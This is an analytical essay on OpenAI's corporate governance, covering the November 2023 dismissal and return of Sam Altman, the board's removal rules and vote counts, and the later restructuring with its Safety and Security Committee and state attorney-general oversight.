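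While the board was evenly split, its directors had tenure in practice, though not in law. Under the 2016 bylaws, a director whose one-year term had expired stayed in office until the members elected a successor, which an evenly divided board could not do. Neither half had the four votes needed to remove a director.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, although early press accounts looked for its cause in the events of autumn 2023. He said he had made no plans because removal was not feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came about when several directors left in quick succession, for reasons he could not recall. On a nine-member board, the four directors who eventually voted against Altman would have needed a fifth vote.

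It is hard to say whether they would have found one. Zilis testified at the trial that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without telling the directors (Robertson, Lopatto and Field 2026, reporting for The Verge). The release was in November 2022, when Zilis was still a director. But after Altman's dismissal she sent him a message of support, saying she had no idea what was going on, so she might not have voted to remove him despite her earlier concern.

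Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee him. The bylaws gave every director the right to inspect the company's books and records, but that right is not much use to a director who does not know that a product is about to launch. Weiss argues more generally that outside overseers may have fewer conflicts of interest than insiders but also know less, and that good motives do not make up for knowing less.

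### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show that their promises about AI are sincere. It credited Anthropic with restraint for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, and contrasted this with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have prompted among competitors. The timing was awkward for OpenAI because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data behind its products, as Nordot notes.

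Altman objected to the paper, and Futurism, citing the New York Times's anonymous sources, reported that he raised the possibility of removing Toner from the board. Futurism treated the argument as one of the last causes of Altman's dismissal. But in a 2024 interview, Toner said the press had made far too much of the paper, which came up in late October, when directors were already discussing Altman's position. According to Fortune (2024), Altman damaged her trust by lying to other directors to get her off the board.

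If Toner is right that Altman lied, the bylaws made the lying more dangerous, because they let directors remove a colleague by written consent, without meeting to hear one another's views. A director whom Altman approached might have known the others' views only from Altman.

Sutskever testified that he thought the paper praised Anthropic, and that he found it a strange thing for a director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". His vote later decided Altman's removal, but around this time he talked with Altman about Toner, one of Altman's critics, leaving the board, and at one point at least he supported it. He did not remember the details, and the published excerpts of his testimony neither confirm nor refute Toner's claim that Altman lied.

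Altman had an arguable case against Toner, because she had publicly ranked a competitor above her own company during a government investigation. But she was also an overseer writing about safety, and for-cause rules exist to protect that kind of disagreement. Under such a rule, Altman would have had to persuade other directors that her writing was misconduct and not just a disagreement about safety. OpenAI's bylaws required only four votes. He and Sutskever would have made two, and Brockman, if he agreed, a third. Unless Toner voted against herself, the fourth had to come from D'Angelo or McCauley.

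### Four votes out of six

Any four directors could remove the other two, fill or abolish the empty seats, and rewrite the bylaws. The table shows who would have had a majority under different line-ups, assuming that every director voted, that Brockman sided with Altman, and that D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner opposed him.

| Board | Against Altman | With Altman | Who has a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
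| Six directors, Sutskever against Altman | 4 | 2 | Altman's opponents |
| Six directors, Sutskever with Altman | 3 | 3 | Nobody |
| Toner removed, her seat empty, Sutskever against Altman | 3 | 2 | Altman's opponents |
| Toner replaced by an ally of Altman, Sutskever against Altman | 3 | 3 | Nobody |
| Ally of Altman added as a seventh director, Sutskever against Altman | 4 | 3 | Altman's opponents |
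| Ally of Altman added as a seventh director, Sutskever with Altman | 3 | 4 | Altman |

If Sutskever had sided with Altman, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed, because a tie removes nobody. Adding one ally of Altman to the board would not have saved him if Sutskever had still sided with the outside directors, because their four votes would have been a majority of seven. But if the board had filled a vacancy with an ally of Altman while Sutskever still supported him, Altman's side would have had four votes and could have removed all three outside directors without giving a reason.

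Removing Toner would not have been enough to save Altman, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have been a majority of three on a board of five. He also needed an ally to take her seat, or one of the three to be frightened by her removal into not opposing him. Such fear would not show up in a count of votes, but Hamilton worried about the same effect on judges with temporary appointments.

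The same rule threatened both sides, so each had a reason to act first and to keep quiet until it had enough votes. The outside directors asked Sutskever for a memo on Altman's conduct. He wrote 52 pages and sent them only to those directors, using disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He didn't include Altman because he thought that if Altman knew of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

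The outside directors were wary of Sutskever too. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that they told him they had feared he was spying for Altman to test their loyalty. The fear was reasonable, since he had recently supported Toner's removal. By 16 November it had eased enough for them and Sutskever to vote, on a video call, to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board.

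## The five days of November 2023

At noon on Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman on a video call that they had dismissed him as chief executive and removed him from the board. They left Brockman off the call. They had voted him off the board too but wanted him to stay at the company. He resigned in protest the same day. The board wrote in a public statement that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Fried and Reiter report that Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, learned of the dismissal only moments beforehand.

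Over the weekend Microsoft, other investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. On Sunday the board refused. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the livestreaming site Twitch, and told employees in a memo that dismissing Altman had been the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, along with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team.

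On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had written the 52-page memo against Altman, but now said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive.

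### What the directors got for leaving

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman and Brockman returned as executives but not as directors. On 8 December a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and Altman regained his board seat only after the firm finished in March 2024. Press accounts at the time presented the inquiry and Altman's absence from the board as terms the outgoing directors had insisted on. OpenAI did not publish an agreement, so it is unclear whether they obtained anything else.

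These gains were modest. Only one of the new board's three seats went to someone who had voted to dismiss Altman, and that board controlled the inquiry and decided how much of it to publish.

Other people influenced the choice of successors. Much of the evidence comes from a spring 2026 trial in Oakland, California, where a jury heard Musk's claim that OpenAI and Altman had abandoned the company's nonprofit purpose. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included the old board's departure and a new board vetted with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

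Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views on candidates and that the board could have ignored his advice, GeekWire reports. He objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Microsoft also suggested 13 or 14 names. OpenAI chose none of Microsoft's preferred candidates at first, according to The American Bazaar, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in March 2024. Microsoft also gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

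### Nobody outside the board could dismiss them

Only directors had the legal power to remove other directors, and none of this gave that power to Microsoft or anyone else. Nadella answered "None" when a lawyer asked him what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its recommendations for the board.

The courts offered little more recourse. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, explains that usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce its directors' duties. No public record shows that an attorney general tried to remove anyone that week.

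The outside directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. Four directors remained once Altman and Brockman had gone. If the voting rules in the 2016 bylaws still applied, any three of them could remove the fourth and fill the empty seats. Under those rules, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have expelled Sutskever and kept Altman out for as long as they liked. Altman could not return until at least two of the three agreed.

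The directors resigned rather than being dismissed. Sutskever confirmed this in his deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) when a lawyer asked whether the board had "agreed to resign" and restore Altman. Altman likewise testified in 2026 that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. On a podcast in 2024, he said the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called that a governance failure.

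It is harder to establish why the directors gave in. The lawyer also asked Sutskever about this, but the published extracts end before his answer, so the evidence about each source of pressure is mostly circumstantial.

### Employees

The board held out against investors and executives for three days, then gave way less than two days after the staff letter. This sequence is the best evidence that the employees' threat mattered most. OpenAI depended on a few hundred people who knew how to build its models, and California law, which voids most non-compete agreements, left them free to leave together. Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs, so the threat carried little risk for them and was easy to believe. They were threatening to bypass the board, whose directors would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no employees.

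Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI paid them partly in equity, which they could not sell on a stock exchange. Outside investors had been preparing to buy some of it, but after the dismissal, according to *Amoral Drift*, investors began to pull out and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. Altman's return allowed the sale to go ahead. It closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

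The note builds a theory on this. Its title borrows the phrase "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way public companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by polluting more. Each small shareholder knows that their own sale will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution take the money. Boards that fear such a bid increase pollution before one arrives.

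OpenAI had no dispersed shareholders of this kind. But it could not afford to pay cash for all the skilled staff and computing power it needed, so it paid partly in equity. The note calls employees and suppliers in this position "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. On this view, OpenAI's founders protected the board from shareholders when they needed to protect it from employees and suppliers.

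The theory, which the note presents as speculation, fits what happened, but so do simpler explanations. Employees who admired Altman, feared for their jobs or thought the board reckless would have signed the same letter. No public data show whether people with large holdings were more willing to sign than those with small ones. Leaving was also not an obvious way to protect the value of OpenAI shares, since a mass departure could have made them worthless. The letter made financial sense mainly as a threat that, if it worked, would let the signatories keep both their shares and the chance to sell some. Investors were already talking about valuing the shares at zero in case it failed.

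Sutskever, the only director who publicly changed sides, was also an employee and a shareholder. His stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His case may be weaker support for the theory than it looks, because he denied having worried about losing his equity, and his testimony about the executives' warnings suggests a different motive.

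If the note is right, protecting overseers requires changes to how a company pays its staff. One of its proposals is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years, and fewer if it doesn't. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay, and some harms might appear only long after employees received their shares.

### Microsoft and the other investors

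Microsoft's influence came largely from OpenAI's reliance on its servers. *Amoral Drift* notes that a substantial part of Microsoft's investment is believed to have been cloud computing credits, which OpenAI could not use with another supplier. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to do this. It reaffirmed the partnership on the day of the dismissal, while privately urging the board to reverse the decision. Nadella testified, according to Courthouse News, that he had not known of the dismissal in advance, and that to stop OpenAI from falling apart he offered a new AI project to Altman, Brockman and anyone who left with them. That offer hurt the board more visibly than the servers did, because the employees' letter relied on it. Musk alleged that Microsoft had helped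 engineer a takeover of the board. Nadella disputed Musk's allegations against the company, and the judge later dismissed all of Musk's claims.

Thrive and the other investors had less leverage. Press reports that week said some of them were exploring a lawsuit against the board, but their case would have been weak because their contract put the mission ahead of profit. They could also refuse to invest more money or to buy employees' shares. The second option put indirect pressure on the directors by giving employees another reason to sign the open letter. The investors had been campaigning since Saturday, but the board still chose Shear on Sunday.

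Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, drew a more general lesson in the Harvard Business Review that December. According to Matteo Gatti's review of the article for Jotwell, Tallarita reasons that investors had no formal say at OpenAI, but Microsoft could hire Altman and his team, which would have been nearly the same as buying the company without paying its shareholders. Any company that binds itself tightly has this weakness, because its people can take their knowledge to one that doesn't. Even if lawyers could remove the weakness with a perfect contract, the company would struggle to raise money, because investors want profit and would prefer competitors with vaguer commitments.

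Tallarita accepts in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) that a watertight design may be possible, but says no corporate planner has found one yet. He thinks companies should keep experimenting, preferably with ways to make safety profitable, and that governments will have to deal with catastrophic risks themselves.

The claim about capital is plausible, but OpenAI is an awkward example. Microsoft committed up to $13 billion without a board seat or a vote on the directors, and venture capital firms bought in on similar terms. Perhaps these investors never expected the board to use its power. Later investors learned from November 2023 that such a board might act, but also that they could defeat it without any votes, so it is hard to predict how the episode will affect their willingness to invest.

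*Amoral Drift* considers unusual kinds of debt as a way around the problem, such as bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals. The company could then pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of equity. But buyers would be hard to find, because startups raise money from wealthy individuals and institutions, and few of them would want a bond that pays less when the company meets its social goals.

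### Executives

The directors worked part-time and had no staff, so they depended on executives for information and did not always get it, as with the launch of ChatGPT. Even the case against Altman came mostly from an executive. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he had believed what she told him without checking it.

The board then made Murati interim chief executive, but within three days of the dismissal she had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Fortune (2026) describes text messages, shown at the trial, that she exchanged with Altman while he was out of office. He asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." She supported his return despite having serious complaints about him. In recorded testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief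 says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

Altman and Brockman also reached the staff quickly. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." This evidence is second-hand, and the number of employees they called is unknown. The board had told employees very little that could counter Altman's version.

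The executives also confronted the directors in person, saying that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that this would be contrary to its mission. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever attributed the remark to Toner and recalled her putting it more directly.

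The reply was defensible as a statement of the directors' duties. They owe those duties to the nonprofit's purpose, and a charity set up to make AI safe might, in an extreme case, serve that purpose better by closing than by continuing. But the reply confirmed to the executives that the directors might let the company collapse. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that at that moment his answer was "definitely" no. If he believed the executives' warning, that view was enough reason for him to change sides, whether or not he was also concerned about his shares.

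Sutskever recalled a proposal that weekend for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose executives would have taken charge. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more favourable, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. Replacing Altman with a competitor's leaders would probably have alarmed OpenAI's staff even more. Directors considered the merger after dismissing him, which suggests that they had not settled on a successor beforehand.

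Legal scholars disagree about who overreached. Fan and Nguyen list a "management coup" among the consequences of OpenAI's structure. Fried and Reiter blame the directors and doubt that investor-appointed directors would have let the dispute go so far. They are probably right about that, but directors whom Microsoft or Thrive could dismiss would also have been less likely to confront a chief executive both companies wanted to keep.

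### An unprepared board

A rival explanation is that the directors lost mainly because they prepared badly and then would not explain themselves, and less because of money and loyalty.

WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that the directors had expected dismissing Altman to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

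Sutskever made similar criticisms under oath. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters. His memo named several people who could confirm its allegations, but he had not spoken to them and knew of no plan for the other directors to do so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, a serious misjudgment for someone who worked with them every day.

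The board said in its announcement that the dismissal followed a "deliberative review process". WilmerHale concluded that the announcement had accurately described the board's decision and reasons, but it also found that there had been no full inquiry, which is hard to reconcile with the board's description of the process.

The directors said little after the announcement. Nadella testified that he never got a clear account of why they had dismissed Altman (The Wealth Advisor, *Microsoft CEO Says He Was Never Given 'Clarity'*, 2026). Some trial witnesses accused the board of following bad legal advice, but experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause (Atkins, *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, 2026). Tallarita suggests that the board's membership was another weakness, because the board included so many AI specialists that its view of the risks may have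 been too close to that of the developers it oversaw.

A fuller explanation would have taken little effort and might have kept some employees on the board's side, but it might not have been enough. Murati knew the evidence against Altman better than almost anyone, since she had supplied most of it, and Sutskever had written it up, yet both signed the letter. They may have signed because the company was falling apart, which might not have happened if the board had had a successor ready and had warned Microsoft. The two explanations are compatible. However well the directors prepared, employees would have had the power to leave and Microsoft the power to hire them, but poor preparation gave both more reason to do so.

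### What stronger tenure would have changed

A fixed term or a rule allowing removal only for cause would not have kept the three departing directors in office, because they resigned. Both rules protect overseers from being voted out, and in the final days the outside directors held a majority of the board's votes.

Stronger tenure might have made a difference in October, when Altman was trying to get Toner off the board. If directors had been removable only for misconduct, they could have taken months to interview witnesses, hear Altman's answers and find a successor, without fearing that one of them would be removed first. Part of the haste that WilmerHale criticised may therefore have come from the directors' insecure positions. But Sutskever also feared that Altman would quash the discussions if he heard of them, and tenure would have only partly addressed that fear.

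The same protection would have covered Altman and Brockman. The board could still have dismissed Altman as chief executive, but it could not have removed either man as a director without showing cause. It might have argued that misleading the board was misconduct. If that argument had failed, both men would have stayed on the board, and Sutskever's change of sides would have split it three to three, instead of leaving the outside directors with the three-to-one majority they had under the actual rules. The tie would have left Altman dismissed as chief executive, but it would also have prevented the outside directors from appointing a permanent successor or filling a vacancy.

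A requirement to give Altman notice and a hearing, like the one the Supreme Court later applied to a governor of the Federal Reserve, would have made the directors test Murati's evidence before relying on it. But it would also have given Altman time to organise employees and investors before the vote, though he managed to do that within three days afterwards.

The directors mainly lacked a successor whom the staff would accept, an assurance that Microsoft would stay neutral, and someone to speak to employees on their behalf. No rule about the directors' terms could have provided these.

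### Whether safety was the cause

WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board led to the dismissal. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. These findings contradicted newspaper reports from the first days, which had presented the dismissal as a fight between people who feared advanced AI and people who wanted to sell it. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

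That last finding does not show that the directors were wrong, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. The inquiry is also limited as evidence because a committee of the new board commissioned it and OpenAI released only a summary of its report. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he was too removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

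The former directors agree that trust was the problem, but they connect it to safety. Toner said soon afterwards that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. At the trial, McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others were copying Altman's dishonesty. She also spoke of growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was overseeing the for-profit company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. On this account, the directors had reason to act without finding a dangerous product, because they had concluded that they could not rely on Altman to tell them if there was one.

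Sutskever's memo suggests the same thing. It opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining executives and setting them against each other. Most of the examples in the published testimony concern office politics, such as conflicting promises about who would run research. In one example closer to safety, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the DSB, OpenAI's deployment safety board, in a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. But Sutskever never asked Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through DSB review or whether Altman had opposed it.

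Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and attributed the conflict to misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

The verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI in an advisory verdict, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims were about OpenAI's nonprofit purpose. Most of the witnesses also had something at stake. The former directors were defending their own decision, and Altman was defending his job, since Musk wanted the court to remove him and Brockman. Sutskever's testimony deserves somewhat more weight. He held billions of dollars of OpenAI equity and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, yet he stood by his view that Altman had lied, and he also criticised the board.

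The evidence best fits the explanation that the directors dismissed Sam Altman over his honesty, which they thought mattered because of what OpenAI was building. It does not support the claim that they discovered a dangerous system and tried to stop it.

Fried and Reiter claim that the OpenAI board, like the one at Ben & Jerry's, brought about the opposite of what it wanted. They argue that the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety, but that Altman stayed and the most safety-minded researchers, including Murati and Sutskever, eventually left to start competing companies. The claim holds up well for Altman, because the directors wanted him out and ended up leaving themselves. It is less certain for the researchers. Sutskever did not leave until May 2024, six months after the crisis, and testified that he went because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.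 Toner and McCauley have also pointed to the loss of senior safety staff, but they date it from Altman's return.

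## OpenAI since the crisis: a new board, a safety committee and two attorneys general

After November 2023, OpenAI's directors filled the board's empty seats themselves, as the nonprofit's bylaws allowed. By December 2025 the board had eight members, according to Fried and Reiter. Altman was back, and D'Angelo was the only remaining director who had voted to dismiss him. Taylor was still chair, and Summers had left. The other five were Desmond-Hellmann; Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

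Altman had some influence over who joined this board, but the public evidence does not support Gioino's claim that he selected it himself. He bargained over the first appointments before coming back, and since March 2024 he has had one vote among several on each new director. A chief executive's opinion of a candidate probably counts for more than one vote, but D'Angelo at least was not his choice.

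In May 2024, shortly after OpenAI disbanded a team working on long-term risks, the board created a Safety and Security Committee. Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman led it, so Altman, the chief executive, was helping to oversee his own decisions. Five senior employees also sat on it. That September the board reorganised it as a committee of directors only. Altman and Taylor left, Kolter became chair and Nakasone joined. The directors set out the committee's powers in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. Altman, as a director, must also have signed it.

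### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped-profit company.

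The plan would have left the nonprofit's directors in office but without a company to oversee. Fixed terms and removal protection could not have prevented this, because the nonprofit itself was proposing to give up control.

Two state attorneys general could object because the nonprofit's assets are charitable. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan emerged, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that operate or hold assets in his state.

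In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It told employees that it had changed course after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) still rejected the arguments of a petition against it, some of which Musk was already making in court. The reversal is good evidence that an outside official can stop a company from bypassing its overseers even when the overseers have not resisted.

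The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held 27% and employees and other investors held 47%. The conversion also removed the cap on investors' profits.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by legal and AI policy advocates, had opposed the original plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome much better than that plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business directly. OpenAI had also given the nonprofit the right to govern artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, but the Foundation no longer has that right.

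### Who appoints and removes whom

The rules come mainly from three documents. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract between the state and OpenAI. Delaware's Statement of No Objection sets conditions, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The third document is OpenAI's new charter, its certificate of incorporation.

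| Office | Who appoints | Who can remove | Term and grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company director | The Foundation's board alone | The Foundation's board; also holders of two-thirds of the votes on shares the Foundation does not own, for up to a third of the board in any 12 months | The states' conditions set no term and require no grounds |
| Foundation director | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board, by simple majority under the 2016 bylaws | One year, with no grounds needed, under the 2016 bylaws, which may have changed |
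| Committee member | Presumably the Foundation's board | Presumably the Foundation's board | The states' conditions set no term or grounds; the chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's |
| Chief executive | The company's board | Two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors | No public term or grounds |

The Foundation appoints the company's directors through a special class of shares, Class N, that only it holds. While the Foundation holds these shares, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of stock that carry a vote on directors. The company also needs the Foundation's approval to change its governance guidelines, or to change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N shares for worse treatment. These vetoes make it hard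 for investors to take over the board by changing the company's rules.

The other shareholders' right to remove directors is new, since OpenAI's investors had no vote on directors in 2023, but it is hard to use. If votes follow shareholdings, Microsoft's 27% stake gave it more than a third of the votes outside the Foundation at the time of the conversion, enough to block any removal. All the other investors and employees together held just under the two-thirds needed. Later fundraising will have changed these proportions.

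Fried and Reiter think the shareholders' right to remove directors matters little, because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seat with someone else it likes. Not For Private Gain raises a greater concern, that shareholders could remove directors they consider too devoted to the mission. On a nine-seat board, they could remove three a year. The Foundation would still control who fills the seats, but a director who angered Microsoft and the other large shareholders could be removed.

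Shareholders have no vote on the Foundation's board, so they cannot remove anyone from the safety committee. Committee members are more at risk from their fellow directors, because the states' conditions let the board keep choosing its own members and do not restrict how it removes them. If the 2016 rule survives, a majority can still remove a director by written consent, without notice or a reason, and Kolter has no more protection from his colleagues than Toner had in October 2023.

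The California agreement names Kolter as the committee's chair at the time of the conversion, but it does not require OpenAI to keep him in that role. The board could replace him with any other Foundation director who is not on the company's board. OpenAI must warn California before materially changing the committee's authority, but not before changing its members.

Altman gained more protection than the safety committee did. Shopifreaks reports that the October 2025 bylaws require a vote of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, up from a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. If nobody else has left since December 2025, the company has eight non-employee directors. Dismissing Altman would take six of their votes,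 so any three could keep him in office.

The Foundation could get around this by replacing the company's directors with others who would dismiss him. But almost all of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to vote themselves or their closest colleagues off it.

### What the committee can stop

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models. It can require changes, including a halt to a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The California agreement also requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the contract to the attorney general but has not published it.

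Fried and Reiter point out that many AI projects are likely to raise some question of safety, so the committee may have a veto over much of what the company does. Not For Private Gain (2026) says OpenAI has not explained what it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the veto reaches that far.

The charter protects company directors who support the committee. On safety and security issues, which include every decision the committee makes, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. No director or officer is liable for following this rule. A director who voted to release a model early because investors needed the revenue would be breaking it.

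The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) argues that the new wording will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. Fried told Gioino that the deletion was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. Fried seems right, since a duty to ignore profit in a defined class of decisions is easier for a court to apply than an adverb in a mission statement.

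The committee still depends on the company to bring decisions to it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for handling dangerous capabilities. Altman or a substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Jordan News (2026), in *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, reports that the committee has final authority over releases. Both can be true if Altman makes the decision and the committee can overrule it.

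Kolter, the committee's chair, has better access to information than the 2023 directors did. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive whatever its directors receive and any other safety information they are given. If the board knew about a launch like ChatGPT's, which Toner discovered on Twitter, failing to tell Kolter would now breach the agreement. The rule would not help him if nobody told the board either.

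OpenAI also agreed to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, this is much better than the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's, where the chief executive directed all the staff. But as of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time for the safety committee, whose members are part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation at the Musk trial as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

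### What the states can do about a breach

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four things:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weakens the Class N shares in some other way
- a move of either headquarters out of California

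A notice that omits material facts does not count, and California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general receives the same notices, except those about the headquarters. Changes to the committee's authority also require advance notice, but the California agreement does not specify how many days.

The attorney general gets notice but not a veto, and would have to negotiate or go to court over any objection. Twenty-one days is a short time for either. Jennings spent more than a year reviewing the original plan and the one that replaced it.

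The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the California agreement, and OpenAI has accepted its jurisdiction. The agreement contains no fines or other penalties, so the state would probably ask the court to order OpenAI to keep its promises. California also kept its ordinary powers over charities. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, so he could reopen the matter if it had not.

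Those ordinary powers may reach further than the contract. Fried and Reiter infer that the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who acted against the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that they could also act if the committee let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Neither attorney general is known to have brought such a case, and a court might be reluctant to second-guess a technical judgment about a model's risks.

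The 2023 board lacked comparable backing. The attorneys general could have sued its members for breaching their duties to the charity, but OpenAI had made them no promises about a halt power, a separate committee chair or advance warning of changes. Under the current arrangement, the power to sue belongs to state officials whom the company cannot dismiss. This avoids one of the problems at Ben & Jerry's, where a judge held that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf.

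The overseers have much less protection. Only the state and OpenAI are parties to the California agreement, so a committee member dismissed for halting a release would probably have to persuade an attorney general to take up the case. California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, and a successor might care less about OpenAI than Bonta or Jennings did.

Nonprofit control could also end without a breach. The Foundation controls the company only while it holds the Class N shares, and the California agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control, but it dropped the idea after the states resisted. A later board could try again, and the states would have 21 days' notice.

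### Directors on both boards

In December 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance". The Week objects that such directors can hardly oversee themselves. The problem is worst for the Foundation's power to remove company directors. Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's right to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless" if directors who serve on both boards feel loyal mainly to the company.

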